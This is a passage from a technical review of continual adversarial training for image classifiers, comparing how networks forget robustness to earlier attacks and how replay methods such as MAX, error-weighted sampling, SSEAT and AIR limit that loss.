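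The search settings might explain this. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 20/255 from its starting point, so unless Zhou and Hua used larger or more steps for this test, the attack could not fully search a budget of 80/255. The jointly trained network's near-identical accuracies, 37.03% and 36.57%, also suggest that the two attacks did not differ tenfold in strength. The experiment supports the idea that the loss depends on training order, but it doesn't show how the loss grows with the budget.

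### A vision transformer

All the networks so far are convolutional. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) includes a pilot study of ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel tiles. The model was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, then Square Attack, then BruSLeAttack, which changes a very small share of the pixels and uses only the model's output scores. It was tested on all three attacks after each stage, and its accuracy on earlier attacks fell as training continued. The paper plots this result but doesn't compare it with a model trained on all three attacks together, so the study shows that a transformer also forgets, but not how much of the loss was avoidable.

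A larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is less convincing. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture on five attacks. The baseline ended with accuracies of 48.22% on FGSM, 49.73% on PGD, 46.46% on CW, 50.38% on AutoAttack and 58.13% on DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small step across the model's decision boundary. They describe this as severe forgetting, but we can't tell how much accuracy the model lost without the figures from earlier stages.

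The test itself also has a problem. The baseline classified only 49.33% of unaltered images correctly, fewer than under AutoAttack or DeepFool. An attacker working on the final model would leave alone any image the model already gets wrong, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The attacked test images most likely came from an earlier or different model. In that case the numbers measure how well the network recognizes stored examples.

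Wang and colleagues also trained several defenses on PGD with a budget of 16/255 and then 8/255, following Zhou and Hua's observation about difficult and easy attacks. The fine-tuned PGD defense ended with 22.71% accuracy on the 50-step attack at 16/255 and 47.95% at 8/255. This isn't naive fine-tuning, because training also included a penalty that kept the model close to the old one. Accuracy would also be lower at the larger budget even without any forgetting.

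### Do separate feature clusters explain the loss?

Zhou and Hua offer an explanation based on the network's internal features. They plotted these features with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as points on a plane and tries to keep similar items close together. In the naively trained CIFAR-10 network, images of one class formed different clusters depending on the attack, so dogs altered by FGSM lay apart from dogs altered by PGD. Zhou and Hua argue that learning the new cluster inevitably makes the network forget the old one.

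The plot shows that the network treats the two kinds of dog image differently, but it can't show that this causes the loss. T-SNE also preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not correspond to a wide gap in the network's features. If separate clusters were enough to cause the loss, we would expect substantial losses whichever attack came first, but on MNIST the loss is about 92 points in one order and a quarter of a point in the other. The old cluster also moves, because PGD examples regenerated after the update will have different features from those produced in the first stage.

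A better test would measure how far each attack moves the network's outputs and check whether larger movements accompany larger losses. Dai and colleagues did something similar for ℓ2 and StAdv attacks during 25 epochs of fine-tuning (an epoch is one pass over the training data). As the two attacks moved the logits farther, the gap between loss on unaltered images and loss under the worse attack also grew. This fits the idea that attacks are harder to resist when they push an image's representation far from the original. It gives limited support to the cluster explanation, because the fine-tuning included both attacks and their theory compares two attacks on one model rather than a model before and after an update.

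### Overfitting to an easier attack

Zhou and Hua also propose that an easy attack takes little effort to learn, so the network overfits to it and settles into a poor solution. Many papers describe a more specific failure with FGSM, which can occur even if the model was never trained on an earlier attack.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a model training on FGSM examples suddenly drops to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. Starting the attack from the unaltered image, taking too large a step, and some choices of learning rate or training length make this more likely. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows an example with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapses, while accuracy under FGSM jumps on both training and test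 images. The network has overfitted to the weak attack rather than to the training set, so ordinary test images don't reveal the problem.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by up to 8, and the network is correct whenever the right class has the highest score. The right class leads by 1.0 on the original image, trails by 0.5 after an increase of 4, and leads by 1.2 after an increase of 8. The lead initially falls as brightness increases, so FGSM takes the full step of 8 and lands on an image that the network classifies correctly. PGD moves in steps of 2 and finds the failure at 4. Because the loss on the FGSM image is already low, training on it does little to correct that failure.

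*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) proposes measuring the distance between the network's logits on FGSM and PGD versions of the same image as a diagnostic. In its experiments, this distance grew rapidly when the collapse began, at around epoch 30 for plain FGSM training and 180 for a faster variant.

On three of four datasets, Zhou and Hua's networks show an outward sign of this collapse, a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD. After PGD and then FGSM training, the CIFAR-10 network reached 60.24% under FGSM and 17.14% under PGD, a gap of 43.10 points. The jointly trained network reached 49.81% and 42.56%, a gap of 7.25 points. The gap was 94.40 points on MNIST and 26.86 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet (30.04% and 3.18%). On CIFAR-100 it was only 9.58 points, smaller than in the jointly trained network. CIFAR-100 was also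 the only dataset on which the network kept its robustness to PGD, so among these four the loss occurred wherever this sign of catastrophic overfitting did.

In a separate test reported in the supplement, Zhou and Hua ran AutoAttack against networks trained on PGD and then FGSM. Accuracy was 0.17%, compared with 34.71% for a network trained on PGD alone. The 17.14% accuracy under ten-step PGD therefore probably overstates the CIFAR-10 network's robustness to stronger attacks.

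But that evidence doesn't settle the cause, because simple forgetting can also reduce robustness to almost nothing. A network trained on PGD and then on clean images, with no FGSM examples in the second stage, had 0.08% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The experiment that would decide it starts from one network trained on PGD and continues it in two ways, with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs. One copy trains on plain FGSM examples. The other trains on FGSM examples with random noise added first, a change that *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes as reducing catastrophic overfitting at no additional cost. The developer measures accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack every few hundred updates. The possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

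- If the copy with noise stays close to joint training and the plain copy collapses abruptly as its FGSM accuracy jumps, catastrophic overfitting caused the published drop.
- If both copies lose PGD accuracy steadily and by a similar amount, the network forgot.
- If the copy with noise loses part of what the plain copy loses, both effects are at work, and the size of the loss in the copy with noise estimates the forgetting.

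Training a fresh network only on plain FGSM with the same settings would show whether those settings cause a collapse without any earlier training. The 2024 paper notes that even N-FGSM, a leading method that adds noise to FGSM to prevent collapse, fails at larger budgets, so on MNIST, where the budget is 0.3, a developer should use a multi-step attack instead. *Fast is better than free* also suggests checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it falls, which takes little compute.

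Defenders would also rarely face the PGD-to-FGSM sequence. A network trained on PGD already resists FGSM fairly well at the same budget, so a defender has little reason to train it on FGSM. The sequence is a useful stress test of update methods, but an organization that learns of a spatial or sparse attack has a different problem, because its model may not already resist that attack.

### Conflict between threat models

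Some losses occur because the attacks conflict. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, measured this for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. The ℓ1 norm sums the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few values by a large amount. Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, either on one norm or on all three, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

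Specialized networks, each trained on one attack, reached robust accuracies of 48.1% on ℓ∞, 68.7% on ℓ2 and 59.5% on ℓ1. A single network trained on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image reached 45.7%, 66.0% and 48.6%. Conflict between the attacks therefore accounts for at most about 3 points of lost accuracy on ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but almost 11 points on ℓ1. At these perturbation budgets, the conflict is real but too small to explain the losses caused by fine-tuning on the new attack alone.

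Croce and Hein also measured those losses, although they were looking for a way to transfer robustness from one norm to another with little compute rather than studying forgetting. They took highly robust published CIFAR-10 networks, including a very large wide residual network for ℓ∞ and another for ℓ2, and trained them for three more epochs on a different norm. They tested with two strong versions of PGD. The table shows the accuracy of these two large networks, with each original network's row first.

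| Trained on | Then three epochs on | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | nothing | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| ℓ2 | nothing | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |

After three epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks alone, the ℓ∞ robustness of a network that had been among the best available fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. When Croce and Hein instead fine-tuned the same network on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together, it kept 54.3% on ℓ∞ but reached only 58.3% on ℓ1, compared with 70.2% after training on ℓ1 alone. At least 20.4 of the 31.7 points lost on ℓ∞ were therefore avoidable. The training attacks took ten steps, so these losses can't come from FGSM's collapse.

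The pattern holds on ImageNet for two small vision transformers fine-tuned for one epoch. The more robust model, XCiT-S, had 41.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. That accuracy fell to 35.9% after fine-tuning on ℓ2 attacks and to 25.2% after fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks.

### Which pairs and orders lose most

The largest losses occur when nothing in the second stage trains the network to resist the earlier attack. This happens with clean images, transferred examples and FGSM examples that no longer harm the network. On CIFAR-10, training on each of these reduced PGD accuracy to between 15% and 17%, and Zhou and Hua's AutoAttack runs suggest that the true robust accuracy after clean or FGSM training is close to zero. The loss depends on whether the training examples still harm the network as it changes, which the word "easy" only partly describes.

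When both attacks are strong, the loss depends on how much their perturbations have in common. That fits the CIFAR-10 run by Dai and colleagues, where the model lost nearly all its robustness to StAdv, a spatial attack. ℓ∞ robustness falls further after ℓ1 training than after ℓ2 training, probably because the ℓ2 budget allows perturbations between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ extremes. ℓ2 robustness is the most durable. In the table above, the ℓ2-trained network lost 8.2 points after ℓ∞ training and 6.0 after ℓ1 training, while the ℓ∞-trained network lost 18.2 after ℓ2 training and 31.7 after ℓ1 training.

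The order of the attacks matters for the same reason. In both Croce and Hein's experiments and Zhou and Hua's, models lose less of their earlier robustness when training moves from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ than when it moves the other way. On MNIST, moving from FGSM to PGD loses almost none, because PGD training also protects against the examples FGSM can find. The CIFAR-100 results are an exception to this pattern, and the settings of the update probably matter as much as the attacks. Zhou and Hua list a learning rate of 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets, while Dai and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.001, a hundredth of their initial training's starting rate. A higher rate changes the weights more in each step, so comparing the losses of robustness in the two studies does not show which attacks' robustness is harder to retain.

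Naive fine-tuning can also reduce robustness to attacks the model was never trained on. Croce and Hein's ℓ2-trained network had 34.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, but only 11.4% after three epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks. A developer who tests only against the attacks used in training would miss this loss.

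## Training on earlier attacks again during the update

The most direct way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier attack is to keep training it on that attack while it learns the new one, which researchers call replay. In most continual learning, replay depends on how much of the earlier data the developer kept. Dai and colleagues point out that defenders are better off because they still know how every earlier attack works and can run it again on the training images. This takes more computation, since each attack has to run against weights that change with every batch.

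### Replay in a curriculum of stronger attacks

Researchers used replay to protect robustness before they studied sequences of new attacks. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained networks on PGD in lessons of increasing difficulty. Lesson 0 used unaltered images, and each later lesson added one attack step, up to seven on CIFAR-10 and ten on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The perturbation budget stayed the same, so more steps meant a finer search. When accuracy on held-out images had not improved for ten epochs, the researchers restored the best weights so far and moved on to the next lesson.

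On SVHN, a ResNet-50 had almost 100% accuracy under six-step PGD after lesson 7, but its accuracy fell below 10% in lesson 9. Cai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss is odd because nine steps within the same budget should usually do at least as much damage as six, so a network that truly resisted nine-step PGD would also resist six steps. The network had probably learned to recognize the particular altered images that each version of the attack produces, much as networks overfit to FGSM.

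Cai and colleagues responded with batch mixing, which in lesson l divides each batch equally among the versions of the attack with 0 to l steps. With their batch size of 200, each of the eight versions in lesson 7 gets 25 images. With a ResNet-50, mixing raised the share of images classified correctly under every version used in the curriculum from 10.72% to 79.02% on SVHN and from 67.48% to 73.36% on CIFAR-10.

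The mixed network kept only 2.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a wider range of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps. The curriculum without mixing kept 41.09%, and ordinary PGD training kept 45.39%. Replay can only preserve what the network learned from an attack, and this network had learned to handle little beyond searches of up to seven steps. Rounding each color value to 4 bits before classification raised its accuracy to 65.93%, but that number is probably too high because Cai and colleagues list no test attack designed to get around the rounding.

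The curriculum did not become standard. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) notes that developers have to decide by hand when to add steps, and reports better results with its own training method. Mixing in earlier material is still common. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) adds original examples when retraining a model on adversarial ones, to protect performance on the original data, and reports that a moderate share of original examples substantially improved all three of its performance measures.

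### Choosing which attacks to run

When the defender knows several attacks, there are four common ways of deciding which altered images to train on:

- MAX runs every known attack on each image and trains on the altered image with the highest loss.
- AVG runs every known attack on each image and trains on all the results, giving them equal weight.
- Random sampling picks one attack for each batch, with equal probability.
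- Error-weighted sampling also picks one attack per batch, but favors attacks that currently fool the model more often.

In the notation used for the accuracy matrix, with K the set of known attacks and m the number of training images, MAX and AVG minimize

$$L_{\mathrm{MAX}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\in K}L\big(h(A_j(x_i,y_i,h)),y_i\big),\qquad L_{\mathrm{AVG}}=\frac{1}{m|K|}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\in K}L\big(h(A_j(x_i,y_i,h)),y_i\big).$$

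MAX trains the model against an attacker who can choose the most damaging method for each image, and union accuracy measures robustness to the same attacker. The AVG loss can fall when the model improves on attacks it already resists well, even if the worst attack remains effective.

With ten-step attacks, training on one attack takes eleven gradient computations per batch. With four known attacks, MAX takes 41 and AVG takes 44. Both sampling methods take eleven no matter how many attacks the defender knows.

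Croce and Hein compared these methods on a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The network's union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks was 7.7%, because it had almost no protection against ℓ1. They fine-tuned it for three epochs with each method and also trained networks from scratch for 80 epochs. The comparison includes MSD, which tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step at every stage of a single PGD search and keeps whichever raises the loss most.

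| Method | Union accuracy after 3 epochs of fine-tuning | Union accuracy from scratch | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.0 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 40.6 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 42.2 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6 | 43.9 | 306 |
| Error-weighted, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 only | 42.2 | 42.4 | 160 |

Every method reached most of the union accuracy of training from scratch. Fine-tuning with MAX took about 23 minutes, while training with MAX from scratch took more than ten hours. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by 2.9 points to 45.2%, and nearly all of that loss comes from the conflict between the attacks described earlier.

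The same approach worked on ImageNet in a single epoch. With error-weighted sampling, the vision transformer XCiT-S kept 36.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 25.2% after training on ℓ1 alone. It gained less accuracy under the new ℓ1 attacks, reaching 28.4% instead of 33.9%.

### Error-weighted sampling

Let $e_j$ be the model's recent error rate on attack j during training. The probability of choosing attack j for the next batch is

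$$p_j=\frac{e_j}{\sum_{i\in K}e_i}.$$

Croce and Hein keep a running average of the error on each attack and reset it at the start of every epoch. They compute it only from batches where they run that attack anyway, so the weighting adds no extra attacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender has just added StAdv to the training of a model that already trains on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The model misclassifies 30% of training images under ℓ2, 60% under ℓ∞ and 90% under StAdv. Each batch uses one attack, chosen with probability proportional to its error rate, so the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Out of 390 batches, about 65 use ℓ2, 130 use ℓ∞ and 195 use StAdv. If the error under StAdv later falls to 45% and the others stay the same, StAdv's probability drops to 33%, and ℓ∞ becomes the most common attack at 44%.

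The new attack therefore gets the most training at first, but never all of it. A weakness of the formula is that it uses the current error rather than the amount of robustness lost. If the ℓ2 error rises from 30% to 40% during the update while the ℓ∞ error stays at 60%, ℓ2 still gets fewer batches, although the network is losing robustness only to ℓ2 attacks. An attack that the network can never resist well also keeps getting a large share of the batches.

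The weighting contributes less than replay. When Croce and Hein chose between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks with equal probability, union accuracy after fine-tuning the ℓ∞ model was 42.2%, the same as with weighting. For models first trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1, weighting added 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively, about as much as the results varied between runs. The clearest gain was 1.3 points, for a larger network trained from scratch.

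Croce and Hein also leave ℓ2 attacks out of the replay. If a linear classifier resists every ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbation within the budgets, it also resists every weighted average of them. Those averages include all ℓ2 perturbations up to a size of about 0.6, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but the fine-tuned ResNet-18 still reached 68.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks without training on any, compared with 68.7% for a network trained only on ℓ2. This works because all three threat models limit the same kind of change to pixel values. There is no similar result that would let a defender skip StAdv or ReColor.

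### Replay over a sequence of four attacks

Dai and colleagues extended error-weighted sampling to arbitrary attacks and compared it with MAX on the CIFAR-10 sequence from the accuracy matrix above. For both methods, they started from the same ℓ2-trained model and fine-tuned it for ten epochs after each new attack. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the hours are for that update alone.

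| Update for | Method | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union, known | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | MAX | 57.07 | 58.67 | 12.51 | 49.03 | 51.32 | 4.00 |
| StAdv | Error-weighted | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 | 2.40 |
| ℓ∞ | MAX | 65.63 | 56.68 | 36.90 | 65.69 | 35.18 | 5.62 |
| ℓ∞ | Error-weighted | 67.30 | 48.07 | 33.38 | 62.52 | 28.96 | 2.27 |
| ReColor | MAX | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 8.45 |
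| ReColor | Error-weighted | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 2.34 |

Naive fine-tuning ended this sequence with a union accuracy of 2.49%. Mean forgetting was 22.22 points with naive fine-tuning, 1.25 points with MAX and 2.59 points with error-weighted sampling. Right after the ℓ∞ update, the naive model was more accurate against ℓ∞ attacks (41.63%) than the models trained with replay, so replay also limits how well the model learns a new attack.

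Most of the difference between the two replay methods comes from StAdv. With MAX, accuracy under StAdv stayed between 56% and 59%. With error-weighted sampling, it fell at each update, from 54.27% to 48.07% to 44.81%. A likely reason is that sampling spreads the same ten epochs over more and more attacks. With four attacks sampled equally, each would get the equivalent of 2.5 epochs, while MAX checks every image against every attack in every epoch.

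A MAX update takes longer as the number of attacks grows because it runs all of them, while error-weighted updates stay at a little over two hours. Naive fine-tuning on ReColor alone took 3.11 hours, longer than the last error-weighted update, because ReColor is slow to run and sampling replaces some of its batches with faster attacks.

A defender with time to spare could instead run the sampling method for longer. After the StAdv update, 25 epochs of error-weighted sampling reached a union accuracy of 50.89% in 5.98 hours, while ten epochs of MAX reached 51.32% in 4.00 hours. MAX was therefore faster and more accurate with two attacks, but this could change with four, because MAX becomes slower.

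Replay methods differ more in their results when the sequence starts with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2. After the update for StAdv, union accuracy over the two attacks was 41.57% with MAX and 29.69% with error-weighted sampling. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 50.75% and 49.48%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see little reason to spend the extra compute on MAX.

### The cost of starting again

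The joint-training runs used as the reference for this CIFAR-10 sequence also show the drawbacks of retraining. The table compares them with the models after the last update.

| Procedure | Union accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MAX | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| From scratch, AVG | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| From scratch, random | 30.76 | 13.15 |
| Last update, MAX | 36.02 | 8.45 |
| Last update, error-weighted | 29.44 | 2.34 |

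Updating with MAX scored 1.42 points below training from scratch with MAX and took about a seventh of the time. Updating with error-weighted sampling scored 1.32 points below training from scratch with random sampling and took less than a fifth of the time. These score differences are small enough that they could change with another training run. Updating saves slightly more time than these figures suggest, because the from-scratch hours count only the epochs up to the best one, while the update hours count all ten.

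Using MAX matters more for accuracy on the union than whether the model is updated or retrained. Both MAX models beat every model in the table trained by another method by more than five points on the union. AVG took nearly as long as MAX from scratch and did no better than random sampling on the union, although all three from-scratch methods had average accuracies between 54.18% and 54.5%. MAX was less accurate on unaltered images, at 84.3% compared with 87.77% for AVG.

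The updated MAX model and the one trained from scratch reached similar union accuracies. The updated model was 4 to 9 points more accurate on ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor, but about 4 points less accurate on ℓ∞. Accuracy is lowest on ℓ∞, so the loss there cancels out most of the other gains when measured by union accuracy.

A fair total includes the earlier stages. The initial ℓ2 training took 8.68 hours, so the whole sequence took about 27 hours with MAX and 16 with error-weighted sampling. If a defender retrains from scratch after every new attack, each of those runs also counts toward the total. Dai and colleagues put the total for four attacks at about 44 hours for retraining and 17 for updating. The 44 hours must refer to a sampling method, since training from scratch with MAX took 61.09 hours for the last stage alone.

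### Replaying stored examples

Some defenders keep altered images instead of running the old attacks again. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the vision-transformer tests above, propose one such method, SSEAT, in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*. They start with a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images. At each stage, they train it on 1,000 images altered in advance with one attack, plus a buffer of up to 1,000 images from earlier stages. A consistency term comparing the new model's outputs with the old model's also applies to the buffer images.

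SSEAT chooses images for the buffer by how uncertain the model is about them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several changed copies of each candidate image, for example by shifting its colors, slanting it or cutting out a patch.
2. Classify every copy and count how many copies the model assigns to each class.
3. Compute the uncertainty score $r(x)=1-\frac{1}{A}\max_c Q_c$, where A is the number of copies and $Q_c$ is the number assigned to class c.
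4. Sort the candidates by score and keep images at regular intervals until the buffer is full.

If the model classifies seven of ten copies as a cat, two as a dog and one as a frog, the score is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. Wang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the image is typical of its class and a high score as a sign that it lies near a boundary between classes. Taking images at regular intervals gives the buffer both kinds. As written, the formula measures how consistently the model classifies the copies, whether or not it is correct, so ten copies of a cat all classified as a dog would score 0.

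After each stage, SSEAT sorts the images already in the buffer together with the 1,000 new ones and keeps every second image from this list of 2,000. If the scores of old and new images have the same distribution, SSEAT discards about half of the remaining images from each earlier attack at every stage. The buffer would hold 500 images from the first attack when training on the second begins, but only about 62 when training on the fifth begins. A defender could avoid this by reserving an equal share of the buffer for each attack.

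Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of SSEAT separately. With the consistency term alone, the model averaged 72.8% accuracy over five attacks and 80.22% on unaltered images. With replay alone, it averaged 74.7% and 81.97%, and with both it averaged 76.4% and 82.92%. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, training without either part left accuracy on unaltered images at 60.52%, so most of SSEAT's benefit is in accuracy on unaltered images. Replay clearly helped in their setup, but they didn't test a buffer of randomly chosen images, so it's unknown whether the uncertainty score helped.

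The effect of buffer size is also unclear. The method's description uses K for the buffer size, but the experiment that varies K labels it as the amount of training data per stage. Accuracy under the five attacks rose from between 70% and 76% with K = 100 to about 92% with K = 1,000, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.50% to 78.80%. The main experiments also used 1,000 images per stage and a buffer of 1,000, yet reached only 74% to 79%. The two sets of results are inconsistent, so they don't show how many old examples a defender should keep.

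### Whether stored examples still fool the updated model

A stored example helps during training only if it is difficult for the model to classify. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct class when training starts. With the usual classification loss, the gradient on the correct class's score has size one minus that probability, or 0.5. After several passes, the probability may reach 0.99 and the gradient 0.01, fifty times smaller. The model now classifies this stored image correctly but may still fail under a new attack on the same original. Regenerated attacks don't weaken in this way because training searches for new ones at every batch.

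SSEAT's results can't show whether its stored examples remained effective, because the test images were also made in advance and not against the final model. The model trained without replay or the consistency term was more accurate on attacked images (68% to 73%) than on unaltered ones, the same warning sign as in the vision transformer's ImageNet results. Another warning sign is that raising the attack budget from 8/255 to 32/255 reduced SSEAT's accuracy by only 1.7 to 3.6 points, although a white-box attacker with four times the budget should do far more damage.

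SSEAT's training formula also includes a search for a new perturbation to add to each stored image. If Wang and colleagues ran that search against the current weights, they partly regenerated the replayed attacks, but the resulting images could differ from the originals by more than the usual perturbation budget.

A developer can check whether the buffer of stored examples still protects the model by keeping the original image with each example. After each epoch of the update, the developer tests the model on the stored examples and on fresh attacks against the same originals. If accuracy rises on the stored examples but falls under the fresh attacks, the buffer no longer protects the model. The developer then needs to regenerate its contents, perhaps once per epoch instead of once per batch to save time.

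Storing fixed examples makes more sense than rerunning the attack when the attack is very slow or when the defender has captured altered images without learning how the attacker made them. Saving storage is rarely a good reason to prefer fixed examples, since all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed and attack code takes much less. A defender who has neither the code nor the examples has to replay synthetic data.

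### When to update and when to retrain

When attackers can already use a new method against a deployed model, updating with replay is usually the right first response. On CIFAR-10, with four known attacks, an error-weighted update takes 2.34 hours and a MAX update takes 8.45, so a defender with a six-hour grace period could finish only the error-weighted update in time. The defender can deploy that update while the MAX update runs on another machine. On larger networks, updating may be the only practical choice. Croce and Hein estimate that one epoch for their largest CIFAR-10 network takes almost three hours with extra training data, so three epochs take about eight hours and a hundred would take more than eleven days.

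Fine-tuning quickly adds robustness to a model that already has some, but not to an undefended one. Three epochs of Croce and Hein's method brought an undefended ResNet-18 to only 29.8% union accuracy and cut its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.4% to 66.6%. The same treatment brought the ℓ∞-trained network to 41.2% union accuracy and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.4 points. Even after 15 epochs, the undefended network had only 76.0% accuracy on unaltered images. Full adversarial training is therefore a better choice for an undefended model.

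Several findings favor retraining from scratch when time allows. Dai and colleagues report that it beat fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, so the small gap on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a harder or different dataset. They also suggest that a network may need more capacity as the set of attacks grows, which fine-tuning the same weights doesn't add. They leave open which approach is better in general, and they don't yet have a reliable way to measure whether a new attack is similar enough to the known ones for an update to suffice.

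A developer can decide in advance how large a shortfall in union accuracy to accept, then update the model with replay as each new attack appears. If the shortfall exceeds that limit and longer fine-tuning with MAX doesn't fix it, the next step is to retrain on all the known attacks. Retraining is also worth scheduling after several updates, even if each one stayed within the limit, because it provides a current joint-training model for comparison. If the retrained model is no better under regenerated attacks, the developer can keep the updated one.

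## Replay without the earlier adversarial examples

A defender can't always run the earlier attacks again. Privacy rules may have forced it to delete the images, or it may never have had the attack's code. In pseudo-replay, the defender instead trains the model on synthetic inputs or features that stand in for the earlier examples. The information about earlier attacks usually comes from the old model itself or from a compact summary that the defender saved before deleting the data.

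### Anisotropic and isotropic replay

Zhou and Hua's method, AIR (Anisotropic & Isotropic Replay), needs only a copy of the model from before the update and labeled images for the new attack. They reason that every adversarial image is a slightly changed version of an original, so images altered by old and new attacks lie near each other. If the updated model agrees with the old one at many points around the new images, it should keep much of the old model's behavior on the earlier attack.

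AIR compares the old and updated models on changed copies of the new adversarial images, because comparing them on the images themselves can make the training goals contradict each other. Suppose a new attack on a picture of a cat makes the old model classify it as "dog". The classification loss then pulls the updated model toward "cat", while the comparison with the old model pulls it toward "dog".

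In isotropic replay, each batch of new adversarial images $X_t$ becomes

$$X_t^{IR}=\mathcal{T}(X_t+\lambda r),$$

where r is random Gaussian noise, λ sets its strength, and $\mathcal{T}$ randomly rotates, crops, flips and partly erases the image. The copies keep their original meaning, so a cat is still a cat. The changes also break up the fine pattern that the attacker computed, which weakens the new attack. With $f_{w_{t-1}}$ as the old model and $f_{w_t}$ as the one in training, the loss is

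$$L_{IR}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w_t}(X_t^{IR}),\,f_{w_{t-1}}(X_t^{IR})\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. If the old model gives a copy 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog, and the new model gives it 40%, 50% and 10%, the loss is about 0.23.

Anisotropic replay blends each image with another image from the same batch:

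$$X_t^{AR}=\alpha X_t+(1-\alpha)X_t^{shuffle},\qquad L_{AR}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w_{t-1}}(X_t^{AR}),\,f_{w_t}(X_t^{AR})\big).$$

Here α is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. A blend of a lion and a tiger belongs to neither class, and Zhou and Hua train the model on such in-between images because future attacks may also produce unfamiliar ones. They first ran the old model on the two images separately and averaged its outputs, as earlier blending methods do with labels. Training sometimes collapsed, which they attribute to errors in the two outputs adding up. They avoided this by running the old model on the blended image.

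A further loss connects the copies to the new attack. It uses R-Drop, a technique that passes an input through the network twice, each time with a different random set of units switched off. If x is a new adversarial image and x′ its isotropic copy, the loss is

$$L_{Reg}=\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(f^1_{w_t}(x)\,\|\,f^1_{w_t}(x')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f^2_{w_t}(x)\,\|\,f^2_{w_t}(x')\big)\Big),$$

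where the superscripts number the passes. The old and new models now agree on the copies, and the new model treats the copies much like the new adversarial images. Together these links tie the new model's answers on the new attack to the old model's behavior. The total objective is

$$L_{AIR}=L_{AT}+\lambda_{SD}(L_{IR}+L_{AR})+\lambda_{Reg}L_{Reg}.$$

$L_{AT}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the new attack, and the two λ values weight the other losses. When both are zero, AIR is the same as naive fine-tuning.

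### AIR compared with joint training

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after both training stages, combining the main experiments with those in the supplement by Zhou and Hua.

| First stage, then second | First task: naive | First task: AIR | First task: joint | Second task: AIR | Second task: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14 | 43.00 | 42.56 | 52.26 | 49.81 |
| PGD, then clean | 15.19 | 41.21 | 44.86 | 77.02 | 72.58 |
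| Clean, then FGSM | 70.60 | 76.73 | 86.10 | 51.48 | 47.65 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, then ℓ2 PGD | 21.88 | 40.11 | 44.84 | 78.34 | 78.39 |
| FGSM, then patch | 21.31 | 40.75 | 43.83 | 73.62 | 57.76 |
| Patch, then FGSM | 17.19 | 30.46 | 57.76 | 54.48 | 43.83 |

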